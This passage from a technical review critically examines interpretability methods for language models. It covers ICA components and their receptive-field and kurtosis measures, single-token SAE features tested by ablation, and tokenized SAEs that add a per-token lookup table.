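| fined the bank | +4.6 | 11 | Yes |

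This example has an ERF of 3, and the procedure stops without trying "court fined the bank". If the component's three other examples have ERFs of 2, 4 and 11, where 11 means that no length tried worked, its average ERF is 5.

The component counts as recovered here even though more than half of its original score is missing. ERF therefore measures how much text makes a component prominent, which can be much less than the text needed for its full score. Rank also depends on the other components, so a component whose score hasn't changed can fall to 16th if the shortened text raises the scores of others. Reaching 15th place is also easier among 768 components than among 2,304.

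Stopping at the first success also makes low values more likely. A component unrelated to the shortened text would have about a 1% chance of ranking in the top 15 of 768 with the right sign on each of up to 11 attempts.

Shortening the text also complicates the measurement by moving the target token towards the start of the input. For example, component C463 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small responds to positions early in a document. Its ERF is 1, so the target token activates it without any preceding text, but removing that text also puts the token at the start of the document, where this component responds.

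The limit of 11 tokens is low for components that Liu and Han fitted with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. A component that needs 12 tokens gets the same value as one that needs 800. In the invented example, if the unrecovered case needed 200 tokens, the average would be 52 instead of 5. Averages in the middle of the range are also ambiguous. Ten examples that need one token and ten that no suffix recovers have an average of 6, though none of them needs six tokens.

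On the ICA Lens project site, Liu and Han call ERF a heuristic and list robustness tests and other recovery criteria as future work. ERF seems good enough to separate components that respond to a word from those that need a paragraph, but I wouldn't rely much on the difference between an ERF of 4 and one of 6.

### Local and contextual components in the same layer

In all three models, most components in the early layers need only the target token or a short suffix. Components that need more text become more common in later layers, but the increase isn't steady. Those that need the most, including those that can't be recovered from 11 tokens, are often most common in the middle layers.

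Every depth has some components that need little preceding text and others that need more. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a component for the word "out" has an ERF of 1, and one for cryptography and computer security has an ERF of 4.4. Layer 6 already has a component for repeated prefixes that the 11-token window doesn't recover.

A component with a low or moderate ERF can also respond to context more than a few tokens back. Component C368 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which Liu and Han label "Gaming language", has an ERF of 3.2. In their test, it scored 16.4 at "by" in a sentence about a video game in which "the healers get overwhelmed by the damage", but −0.3 in a matched sentence about a manager whose team gets overwhelmed by the workload. The words just before "by" are nearly the same in both sentences, so the difference must come from further back. ERF is an average over a component's strongest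 examples in the corpus, and many of C368's could be tokens that suggest gaming almost by themselves.

### Heavy tails

Liu and Han use excess kurtosis to measure how far a component's scores depart from a bell curve. If a direction $v$ has scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ on $n$ tokens, with average $\bar{z}$, its excess kurtosis is

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2\right)^2} - 3$$

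The fourth power gives a few extreme scores a lot of influence, and subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a bell curve. In the earlier example, where a direction gives 0 on 99% of tokens and +10 or −10 on the rest, the numerator is 100 and the denominator is 1, so the excess kurtosis is 97. If the same direction were active on only 0.1% of tokens, its excess kurtosis would be 997. When the other scores are close to zero, kurtosis mostly measures how rarely a direction is active.

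Components with higher kurtosis tend to have smaller ERFs. The rank correlation between the two is between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. This is intuitive, because the word "after" is rare and can produce a very high score each time, while a topic may raise the scores of many tokens moderately. GPT-2's component for "after" has a kurtosis of 298, compared with 7.8 for one that responds to geopolitical conflicts. There are exceptions, such as a Qwen component that seems to respond to a memorized string in code, which has a kurtosis of 184 but needs more than 11 tokens to recover its score.

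The top-15 rule probably produces part of this correlation. Every component has a variance of one, so those with high kurtosis tend to have higher peaks. The "after" component scores about −22 in Liu and Han's test sentences and could lose two-thirds of that while remaining one of the strongest components at the token. A component that peaks at 8 could lose far less before dropping out of the top 15. Defining recovery as reaching a fraction of the original score would show how much of the correlation remains.

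Liu and Han's finding that ICA directions have higher kurtosis than SAE decoder vectors is easy to misread because it leaves out the SAE's threshold, which can raise kurtosis substantially. Suppose a direction has bell-curve noise with a variance of one on 99% of tokens and a score of 5 on the other 1%. Its excess kurtosis is about 3. A threshold of 4 sets the noise to zero and raises the excess kurtosis to about 95.

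Gemma's feature 9501, from the overlap test, shows how large this effect can be. Its low firing rate implies an excess kurtosis of roughly 390 or more for its thresholded scores, while the matching ICA component has a kurtosis of 10. For this pair, the SAE scores that researchers normally use are more selective than the ICA scores, so the comparison doesn't show that ICA scores are the more selective of the two.

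Liu and Han also used the reading directions for ICA, so the SAE's encoder rows would have been a closer match than its decoder vectors.

### What 150 random components respond to

Liu and Han's audit is a better guide to ICA components in general than the bank traces, because it covers all 50 randomly sampled components per model, including the nine in the overlap test. For each component, they labelled the side with the strongest score.

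The annotator first checked a component's ERF and its highest-scoring examples, then wrote a short label. To test the label, they wrote matched pairs of sentences, one that should activate the component and one that shouldn't, and revised the label if the scores didn't fit. For the "after" component, "The puppy ran after the ball" scored −22.7, while the same sentence with "through" instead of "after" scored +1.5.

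Of the 150 components, 127 received a high-confidence label, 8 a medium-confidence one and 7 a low-confidence one. The other 8 were unclear. Liu and Han also sorted the components by the kind of pattern they respond to:

| Type | Components | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 54 | "After" |
| Phrase | 33 | "Because of", "as a result of" |
| Form | 11 | The letter Z |
| Sentence | 20 | Conditions that start with "if" |
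| Global, long-range, position or more complex | 25 | Immigration policy; repeated prefixes |

The first three types add up to 98 components, about two-thirds of the sample. ICA components are therefore not broad in general, even if some of them follow a subject through a passage. The embedding layer has no context to respond to, but only five of the 150 components came from it, so it doesn't explain this result.

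These types aren't independent evidence for the ERF results, because the annotator looked at the ERF before choosing a type. Liu and Han also didn't audit a random sample of SAE features in the same way, so the audit can't show whether ICA components are broader on average than SAE features.

A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new test sentences and scored each from 0 to 10. This auditor found 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported, and gave 112 of the 127 a score of at least 8. These results are encouraging, but the auditor knew the original labels and wrote the sentences to test them, which is an easier test than labeling the components without seeing those labels. Sentences based on a label are also unlikely to reveal whether a component responds to something else.

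Several of the auditor's revisions replace a broad label with a particular token in a particular context. The auditor changed "Scientific research, Citation" to the full stop at the end of a title in a reference list. That component scored −16.0 on a reference to the paper *Attention Is All You Need* but only +0.1 on an ordinary sentence about the same paper, so scientific content alone isn't enough to activate it. The auditor changed "Polynomial, Quadratic expression" to the minus sign in algebra. That component responds to a narrow set of tokens, but its ERF of 4.2 shows that it also depends somewhat on context, much like Bricken and colleagues' features for "the" in different kinds of writing.

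By contrast, component C140 in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small needs no preceding text (its ERF is 1) but responds to several related words. Liu and Han label it "Dead, Killed", which the auditor changed to "died / killed / dead token". Defining "local" as "responds to one word" would therefore misclassify this component.

An ERF of 1 means that the token alone is enough to activate a component, but context could still change the score. ERF also doesn't show whether C140 represents death or just a short list of words. Testing the component on "fatal" and "passed away", and on "dead" in "dead battery", would help answer that.

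C67, the financial component from the bank sentence, may be a similar case. In a chart of the components active at four occurrences of "bank", Liu and Han classify the financial component in layer 6, probably C67, as a word component, meaning that it depends mainly on the identity of the token. If this is C67, their classification supports the less interesting explanation of the trace, that "bank", "deposit" and "cash" each activate the component separately. That would also explain why a financial component was still active at the river's "grassy bank".

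### Why local directions are easier to label

A component that responds to "after" is easy to label because its top examples all end in that word. But if a component responds to a heading that repeats the format of an earlier one, its top examples may look unrelated until the annotator scrolls up to the first heading.

Liu and Han use this to explain an older result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that directions with higher kurtosis tended to have better automatic labels. The correlation was weak, and they give it as 0.24 in the text but 0.15 in the table.

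Their labelling method came from OpenAI's earlier work on neurons. They gave GPT-4 five text fragments of 64 tokens each, with a direction's activation at every token, and prompted it to explain what activates the direction. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activations in ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The direction's interpretability score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

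This method gives higher scores to labels that specify exactly which tokens are active. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features from one layer as examples. The labels for the number 5 and the letter W scored 0.57 and 0.55, while "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. Five features are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this gap if a topic label leaves the scorer to guess which words in a legal text are active. They also note that language models sometimes struggled to find patterns that depend on the previous or next token.

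The 2023 study compared 150 SAE features per layer with ICA components, PCA components, random directions and the model's own coordinate axes. The SAE features had clearly higher average scores in the early layers, but they were comparable to ICA by layer 4 and had almost no advantage in the final layer. ICA was the best of the alternatives, even though Liu and Han say this baseline used the kind of off-the-shelf implementation they found unreliable. The study is therefore weak evidence that SAE features are inherently easier to interpret than ICA components. Liu and Han's audit doesn't settle the question either, because it used human labels and had no SAE group.

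The unclear components in that audit give some support to the idea that context makes labelling harder, since seven of the eight had an ERF of at least 4.6. But six of the eight had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, so many of them may not respond to anything in particular. A direction with no strong preference would be hard to label, and it would also be unlikely to reach the top 15 on a short suffix. The lack of preference would then explain both the high ERF and the poor label.

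Later scoring methods test separately which texts activate a direction and which tokens do. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two of them. In detection, a language model receives a feature's label and several texts and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the model decides whether the feature is active on the marked tokens.

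Take a feature that responds to "the" in writing about machine learning. Three possible labels would do roughly as follows:

| Label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| The word "the" | Poor, because almost every text contains it | Good |
| Writing about machine learning | Good | Poor, because the label doesn't say which words to mark |
| "The" in writing about machine learning | Good | Good |

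Paulo and colleagues also note that labels describing only tokens can do well on fuzzing but worse on detection, especially when the tokens are common. A label can therefore score high on fuzzing while missing the context entirely, or score high on detection while describing the topic but not the word.

Both scores depend on deciding when a direction is active, so applying them to ICA components would require a cut-off. The scores also depend on the rest of the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which uses both methods, attributes most of the variation in automatic interpretability scores to choices in the pipeline.

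The length of the examples can affect a component's label. Paulo and colleagues wrote their labels from 32-token examples and left "long-range" features for future work. Liu and Han's annotator, who could look at the surrounding document, gave Gemma's component for repeated prefixes a high-confidence label. A 32-token window would often leave out the first occurrence of the prefix, and the same component could then seem to respond to nothing in particular.

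## SAE features that respond to one vocabulary item

More than a third of the ICA components in Liu and Han's audit respond to a particular word. Cho and colleagues looked for SAE features that do the same and tested how the model behaves without them. They call a feature single-token if one vocabulary item and its variants dominate its activation. Such features are useful for comparing SAEs because it is easy to check whether two SAEs both have a feature for "follow". It is much harder to tell whether a feature for legal language in one SAE corresponds to a feature for court cases in another.

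The study came out in July 2026 and covers 3.9 million Neuronpedia features from SAEs for six models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama. An earlier version for an ICLR 2026 workshop, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, covered 3.5 million features in five models.

### Gap, purity and complete words

Neuronpedia lists the tokens at which each feature has its highest scores. Cho and colleagues take the top 20 and compute two numbers from them. The gap ratio compares the highest score $v_1$ with the second-highest, $v_2$:

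$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 slots that the most frequent word occupies. Forms that differ only in capitalization, leading spaces or endings such as "-s" and "-ed" count as the same word.

A hypothetical feature has a top score of 10 at "bank" and a second-highest score of 6 at "lender", and 14 of its 20 slots hold "bank", "Bank" or "banks". Its gap ratio is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4, which passes the threshold of 0.3, and its purity is 14/20 = 0.7, which passes the threshold of 0.6. It must also pass the complete-word rule, which requires the token to start with a space, as the token for "bank" does mid-sentence. This rule excludes fragments such as "ignty", the end of "sovereignty".

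The formula allows $v_1$ and $v_2$ to belong to the same word. One of the published examples, a GPT-2 feature for "follow", has a purity of 1.00 and a gap ratio of 0.40. A purity of 1 means that every slot holds a form of "follow", so the gap ratio compares two scores that both belong to "follow".

If the slots can hold repeated occurrences of a word, the gap ratio is a seriously flawed measure of how far one word dominates. A feature that scores 10 at every "bank" and 0 everywhere else has a purity of 1 but a gap ratio of 0, so the rule rejects it even though it detects the word perfectly. A feature that scores 10 at one "bank", 7 at eleven others and 7 at eight unrelated words has a gap ratio of 0.3 and a purity of 0.6, so it passes. Comparing the top word's best score with the best score of any other word would avoid the problem.

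Cho and colleagues set their gap threshold well below 0.77, a value that only 1% of randomly generated score profiles exceed. They call the threshold conservative for this reason, but random profiles pass a lower threshold more easily, which is a reason to call it lenient. A smaller problem is that seven of the eight purities in their list of examples, such as 0.81 and 0.64, aren't multiples of 0.05. Purities counted out of 20 slots would be, so either the number of slots or the way of counting must have varied.

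### How the rules change the count

The number of single-token features in GPT-2 Small depends heavily on the thresholds, and even more on whether fragments count:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Fragments allowed? | Features | Published percentage | Average per layer | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes | 7,171 | 29.2% | 598 | 2.43% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 4,227 | 17.2% | 352 | 1.43% |
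| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 364 | 1.48% | 30 | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | No | 148 | 0.60% | 12 | 0.05% |

The published percentages are 12 times too high as shares of the features examined, because a count over all 12 layers was divided by the 24,576 features of one layer. The last two columns correct this.

At the main thresholds, 4,227 features pass the other two rules. Excluding fragments removes 91% of them, leaving 364 features for whole words. The removed features may be just as specific as the rest, because a fragment is also a vocabulary item, so 4,227 is a better count than 364 of the features that respond to one vocabulary item.

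The count also depends on Neuronpedia's list. When Cho and colleagues exported the top ten tokens again and applied the same thresholds, only 164 features passed. They warn that the two exports aren't on the same scale.

Many more features qualify under a broader definition that includes any feature that responds to at least one token without context. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) fed single tokens to GPT-2 without any other text and found that 76% of the features in layer 8 met this definition. Under Cho and colleagues' gap and purity rules, exactly one feature in that layer is single-token.

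### Why GPT-2's word features are in layer 0

Of the 364 features, 331 (91%) are in layer 0, 17 are in layer 1, and no later layer has more than four. Cho and colleagues think this supports the idea that layer 0 encodes a token's identity before attention brings in information from other tokens.

Neuronpedia lists this SAE's input as the residual stream before the first layer's attention and MLP have run. At that point the activation is the token's embedding plus a vector for its position in the text, so no feature can respond to context. Given this, it is surprising that only 1.35% of the features pass. Many of the others presumably respond to word fragments or to several related words, and some may fail because they give nearly the same score at each occurrence of their word.

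Layer numbering also differs between SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) placed its "layer 0" SAE after the first layer's attention and MLP. The GPT-2 SAE at the same depth is numbered layer 1, and 17 of its features (0.07%) pass.

Two other studies partly support a decline with depth. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that feature activations spread more widely across different tokens in the later layers of trained Pythia models. *ScopeSAE* (2026) picks the layer that matters most for the prediction at each token. In Llama 3.2 1B, most features for word families came from shallow layers, but 34.8% came from deep ones.

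### How close the decoder vectors are

Cho and colleagues also report that the decoder vectors of single-token features in GPT-2's layer 0 cluster more tightly than those of other features. The average cosine between two of them is 0.103, which is 4.7 times the average of 0.022 for the rest. These cosines correspond to angles of about 84 and 89 degrees, so the clustering is weak and a typical pair of single-token features is still nearly at a right angle.

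Some of the difference may come from the complete-word rule, since the ratio is 4.7 with the rule and 3.4 without it. Tokens that start with a space may share something in their embeddings that is unrelated to how selective their features are. Cho and colleagues call the comparison group polysemantic, but it contains every feature that fails any of the rules, including the fragment features that pass the gap and purity rules.

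The decoder vectors of single-token features point towards the embedding of their top token, with an average cosine of 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other features. This is expected in a layer that consists of embeddings plus positions, but the alignment suggested a way to look for single-token features without using their scores.

### A second detector for Llama Scope

The rules classified almost no features in the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B as single-token. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained these SAEs with TopK and then replaced the TopK step with a fixed threshold. Cho and colleagues attribute the scarcity of single-token features to this conversion, which they say changes the distribution of scores. That explanation is hard to accept because scores above the threshold keep their values, so the conversion should barely affect the 20 highest scores, which are the only ones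 the rules use.

The gap ratio is a more likely cause. Cho and colleagues report gap ratios up to 0.76 for Gemma Scope but only 0.17 for Llama Scope. Features that respond with similar strength to every occurrence of their word would produce gap ratios this low and still be good detectors of that word.

An ablation test needs features to ablate, so Cho and colleagues built a detector that uses no activations. It works as follows:

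1. Compute the cosine between a feature's decoder vector and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Take the token with the highest cosine as the feature's target.
3. Compute a gap ratio from the two highest cosines.
4. Select the feature if this gap is in the top 1% for its layer and the highest cosine exceeds 0.2, unless the target is whitespace or a special token.

This detector finds 2,872 "single-token" features across Llama's 32 layers, meaning features whose decoder vectors each point towards one token's embedding. Each feature was active on its target token at least once in 4,096 test sequences. This is a weak test, because a feature could pass it and still be active on many other words, and nobody has shown that these features activate only on their target tokens.

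Step 4 also limits the detector to selecting about 1% of a layer's features. Llama's layer 1 has 328 detected features out of 32,768, which is exactly at the limit. The limit also undermines a comparison of eight types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Six of them had between 0.92% and 0.99% single-token features, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function makes little difference to prevalence in that layer. But with a limit of about 1%, the percentages could have differed much only if some were lower.

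### Do larger models have fewer of them?

Under the original rules, the published share of features that respond to one vocabulary item falls from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. Most of the GPT-2 figure comes from the SAE on the embeddings, which has no equivalent in Gemma Scope. Without that SAE, GPT-2 has 33 such features, or 0.13% calculated the same way, which is lower than in Gemma 2 2B and about the same as in Gemma 2 9B.

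Cho and colleagues draw no inference about this trend from GPT-2 and regard the two Gemma 2 models as the cleanest comparison. The percentages for those two models imply about 77 features in one and 23 in the other, counted over all layers. The difference is real, but it comes from two models and depends on the gap ratio.

The trend for layer 0 alone, from 1.35% to 0.50% to 0.01%, is even less convincing because it seems to mix the two detectors. The 0.50% for Gemma 2 2B matches the 82 features that the embedding-based detector finds in layer 0, which is more than the original rules find in the whole model. In Gemma 2 9B, the embedding-based detector finds 76 features there, or 0.46%. The decline between these two models therefore almost disappears when the same detector is applied to both, though the detector's ceiling could hide a larger difference.

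Cho and colleagues report that single-token features are 46 times as common in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B as in Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Finding 23 such features out of 16,384 and one out of 32,768 would give a ratio of exactly 46, so the figure probably depends on a single Llama feature, in which case a second would halve it. The workshop paper gives the same factor for layer 0 only. With the embedding-based detector, the shares are 0.55% and 0.27%, a factor of two.

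### Removing a feature

To test whether the model uses these features, Cho and colleagues ablated them one at a time. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its decoder vector, multiplied by its score, from the residual stream and ran the rest of the model. They then measured the change in the logit of the feature's target token. A logit is the number the model gives each vocabulary item before converting these numbers into next-token probabilities.

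For each single-token feature, they also ablate random features from the same SAE that have a similar average score, at the same positions. In 178 of the 208 layers, ablating the single-token features lowers the target's logit significantly more than ablating these controls, after correcting for 208 tests.

| Model | SAEs | Significant layers | Median change in logit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
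| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

The effects are consistent but mostly tiny. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.0024 lowers the odds of the target token by about 0.2%, and the drop of 0.37 in Llama lowers them by about 31%. Cho and colleagues call the features causally necessary, which seems too strong for most of these models.

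The result of the ablation test also depends on which logit it measures. When a feature for "sovereign" is active at "sovereign", the model is predicting the next word, which is rarely "sovereign" again. Neuronpedia has a feature of this kind in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small that is active on 0.008% of tokens. Its decoder vector promotes "sovereign" most, but also "immunity", "citizen" and "issuer", which are natural continuations. The ablation test measures only the effect on "sovereign" and would miss any effect on "immunity", although the feature is probably more useful for predicting "immunity".

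The detector selects features whose decoder vectors resemble the target's embedding. In a model that uses the same vectors to read and to predict tokens, subtracting such a decoder vector will tend to lower the target's logit regardless of what the feature does. Cho and colleagues therefore ran a test with controls chosen for their alignment with the same embedding. Single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers. In layer 1 of Llama, however, the average drop was 1.91 for single-token features and 1.32 for the controls. The controls were also much less aligned with the target than the features they were meant to match, so alignment could account for more of the drop than this comparison suggests.

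### Early and late layers

In the Gemma models, ablating a feature lowers the target's logit more in later layers. For Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the average drop is 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. This makes sense, because a late feature has few layers between it and the output.

Early features disrupt later layers more in total than late features do. Cho and colleagues measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the activation at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, and gives a logit and a rank for every token. For Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the total disruption to later layers is about 29,000 for features in the first quarter of layers and 4,000 for those in the last quarter. But early features also have more layers left to disrupt, about 22 on average compared with three. If the total is a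 sum over later layers, as its name suggests, this difference could account for nearly all of the result.

In the Gemma models, late features act on the output, while early ones act on later layers. Llama doesn't follow this pattern. Its average drop in the output logit is largest in layer 1, at 1.83, and only 0.11 in layer 30, so the pattern may not extend to other models.

### What "recovery" measures

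The last column of the table gives the fraction of features for which the target token's rank in the logit lens at most doubles after ablation. For example, a token that starts at rank 40 counts as recovered if it falls no lower than rank 80. Cho and colleagues read the high values for Llama Scope, 96% to 98%, as a sign that other features compensate for the missing one. The values for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 are 62% to 71%, and they conclude that Gemma 2 relies more on individual features.

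The name "recovery" is misleading because the logit lens is applied at the same layer as the ablation, before any later part of the model could repair the effect. A high value means only that the ablation didn't change the rank much.

A simpler explanation for why the rank of "bank" didn't change in Llama is that the logit lens uses the model's output matrix. Gemma 2 uses one matrix both to turn tokens into embeddings and to turn final activations into predictions, while Llama 3.1 8B has a separate matrix for each. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared SAE features with both matrices. In Llama's early layers, many features matched a coherent group of tokens through the input matrix, but almost none did through the output matrix. An early Llama feature for "bank" would therefore add little to the logit lens's score for "bank", and ablating it would leave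 the word's rank nearly unchanged even if no other feature compensated.

About 60% of the single-token features that Cho and colleagues tested in Llama are in the first six layers, where this problem should be greatest. A token that starts far down the ranking can't fail the test either. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a token at rank 70,000 can't double its rank.

The size of the logit changes is also evidence against redundancy. If other features compensated for the ablated ones in Llama, the output should hardly change, yet Llama has by far the largest median drop in the table. But separate matrices are probably not the full explanation, because Gemma 3 1B uses a single matrix and still has a recovery of 91% with Gemma Scope.

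Cho and colleagues ran Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek model built on it. Any difference between Gemma Scope and Llama Scope could therefore come from the models, the SAEs or both, even though the abstract presents it as a difference "on the same base model".

### Different dictionaries for the same model

Comparing SAEs trained on the same model gives better evidence that the dictionary matters. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in which a Gemma Scope SAE and a BatchTopK SAE for the same layer both had a feature for the same token. Ablating the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers almost twice as much as ablating the Gemma Scope feature, and moved the target's rank by an average of 278 places rather than 196. Recovery was nearly identical, at 67.5% and 65.6%.

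The BatchTopK dictionaries have twice as many features, so this doesn't isolate the activation function. In a more controlled test, which used TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of equal size on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating a feature moved the rank by 311 places for JumpReLU and 200 for TopK. Cho and colleagues conclude from this reversal that the activation function can't explain the differences between families, which leaves other parts of the training recipe as possible causes. But which type has the larger effect also depends on the measure. In the same SAEs, the target's logit fell by an average of 0.152 for the sparsest TopK SAE and about 0.04 for JumpReLU.

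The effect of sparsity is easier to interpret, because the model, layer and dictionary size all stay the same:

| Features a TopK SAE may use per token | Average change in the target's logit |
|---|---|
| 25 | −0.152 |
| 50 | −0.094 |
| 75 | −0.060 |
| 100 | −0.036 |

A plausible reason is that an SAE with a larger budget spreads the information about a word over more features, so removing one does less damage. Individual features vary a lot around these averages (the per-feature rank correlation is only 0.08), and JumpReLU SAEs don't show this trend. Still, the model is the same in every row, so a fourfold difference in how much it seems to rely on a word feature must come from the dictionary.

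Dictionary size also affects how many single-token features exist. In GPT-2 Small, their published prevalence rises from 0.8% with four features per dimension to 1.48% with 32, so a dictionary eight times as large has about 15 times as many of them. When the dictionary has spare capacity, such a feature benefits the SAE more if its word is common in the training text. None of the rules for identifying these features requires them to be active at every occurrence of their word, so some may miss occurrences.

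The choice of dictionary matters more for some words than for others. In Gemma 2 2B, matched Gemma Scope and BatchTopK features disrupted a similar number of later layers in 93% of pairs for code and mathematics tokens, but in only 29% for function words. In layer 22, for example, both SAEs have a feature for "al". Neuronpedia's labels connect both with the citation abbreviation "et al.", so a reader comparing labels would take them for the same feature. However, ablating the Gemma Scope feature lowers the logit of "al" by 0.38, compared with 2.72 for the BatchTopK feature.

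## Token features that come from the training text

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* found single-token features mostly in layer 0. However, most SAE features in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small can also activate on a lone token, even though eight layers of attention could have added context by then.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm attribute token features largely to the training text, which repeats common words and word pairs so often that an SAE benefits from having features for them. If they are right, a dictionary full of these features may reflect word frequencies more than what the model has learned.

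### Why a frequent word gets a feature

The reconstruction loss covers every token in the training text, so how much a feature lowers the loss depends on how often it is active and how much error it removes each time.

In a million tokens, "the" might occur 50,000 times and passages about bank fines might cover 100 tokens (both numbers are invented). A feature that removes an error of 2 at each "the" would lower the total error by 100,000. A feature that removes an error of 50 at each token about bank fines would lower it by only 5,000, so an SAE with room for one of them would reduce the total error more by learning the feature for "the".

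Dooms and Wilhelm found that about 2,000 short token sequences in OpenWebText are each more than a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence. They also found that RES-JB, a public GPT-2 SAE, reconstructs common tokens more accurately than rare ones and with fewer features. The effect was weaker for word pairs.

Exact repetition can explain only part of this. A given first word always produces the same activation, but a few words later the preceding text is usually new, so the activation is new too. The argument therefore also requires the activation at "the" to be similar wherever "the" occurs.

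### How much of an activation comes from the last few tokens

To test this, Dooms and Wilhelm used cosine similarity to compare the activation at the end of a text with the activation computed from only the last one, two or three tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens generally gave a good approximation of the full-text activation at every depth.

A high cosine can mislead because all activations may share a large component unrelated to the token. To avoid this problem, they ran a harder test on about 38,000 texts of 128 tokens. For each text, they searched the whole vocabulary for the token whose activation, when processed alone, was closest to the activation from the full text. In every layer of every model they tried, this was the text's last token more than 20% of the time, counting variants in capitals and spacing as the same token. One of the models, Gemma 2B, has a vocabulary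 of about 256,000 tokens, so a random guess would be right far less than 1% of the time.

However, the model doesn't predict text as well from the shortened versions, as the longer online version of *Tokenized SAEs* acknowledges. Wider context can account for a small part of the squared error and still matter a lot for prediction, so training an SAE only on squared error does little to make it represent wider context well.

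### Which features a lone token can activate

In layer 8 of RES-JB, 24% of the features didn't respond to any lone token. (The online version describes the same 24% as features that respond to no short sequence at all. But it also gives 76% as the share that a lone token activates, so the first description is probably the correct one.)

The other 76% of the layer's features respond to at least one lone token, but not all of them are token features. Dooms and Wilhelm checked whether the lone tokens that activate a feature predict where it is active in longer texts. The lone token with the highest score did so for 39% of these features (about 30% of the layer), and at least one lone token did so for 66% (about 50% of the layer). The rest of the 76%, roughly a quarter of the layer, seem to respond more to other tokens in ordinary text. Some of them may respond to position, since a lone token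 is also at the start of its text.

Dooms and Wilhelm classified the first 21 features of this SAE by hand, and the results give a similar impression. Thirteen of the features respond to a token or a set of tokens regardless of context, such as "Pier", "recipe", "told", or the set "weeks", "months" and "years". Others depend on a pair of tokens, such as those that respond to the token after "sorry" or to the "s" in "20s".

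### Adding a lookup table

The proposed remedy is to supply the SAE with a separate vector for each token, so that it doesn't need features for this purpose. A tokenized SAE computes its scores as before but adds one term to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x_t) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

$W_{\text{lookup}}$ is a table with one vector per vocabulary item, and $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$ is the vector for the current token. Each vector starts as half the activation that the model produces for that token alone, and training then adjusts it. For example, if the activation at "bank" is (6, 3) and the table's vector for "bank" is (6, 0), the features need to reconstruct only the remaining (0, 3).

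The encoder still receives the full activation of (6, 3), so features can respond to the token as well as its context. In earlier experiments, Dooms and Wilhelm removed the token's direction from the encoder's input too. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds separately at "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge". Without the token directions, such features tended not to activate directly.

In GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs reached the final reconstruction error of ordinary SAEs 6 to 10 times faster and needed about 25% fewer active features for the same error. They also did better in three layers of the larger Pythia 1.4B. In layer 16, for example, replacing the activation with the tokenized SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 5.5%, compared with 8.1% for the ordinary SAE.

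Part of this advantage could come from size, because the table adds 50,257 vectors to a dictionary of 12,288 features. When a commenter on the online version of *Tokenized SAEs* raised this, the researchers replied that a tokenized SAE with eight features per dimension beat an ordinary one with 64. The comparison is reasonably fair, since the two have about 56,000 and 49,000 vectors. But the ordinary SAE had trained on only 130 million tokens and was improving slightly faster at the end. There is therefore better evidence that the table speeds up training than that it helps at equal size after full training.

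### What the remaining features respond to

With the table, fewer than 5% of the features activate on any token by itself. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each of five layer 8 SAEs without knowing which SAE each feature came from. They scored consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions) and complexity from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning).

| SAE | Consistency | Complexity |
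|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard with lookup table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK with lookup table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The table raised complexity considerably compared with the two SAEs trained in the same way. The gain over RES-JB, the SAE that motivated the project, is only 0.4 or 0.5 points, which is small for samples of 20.

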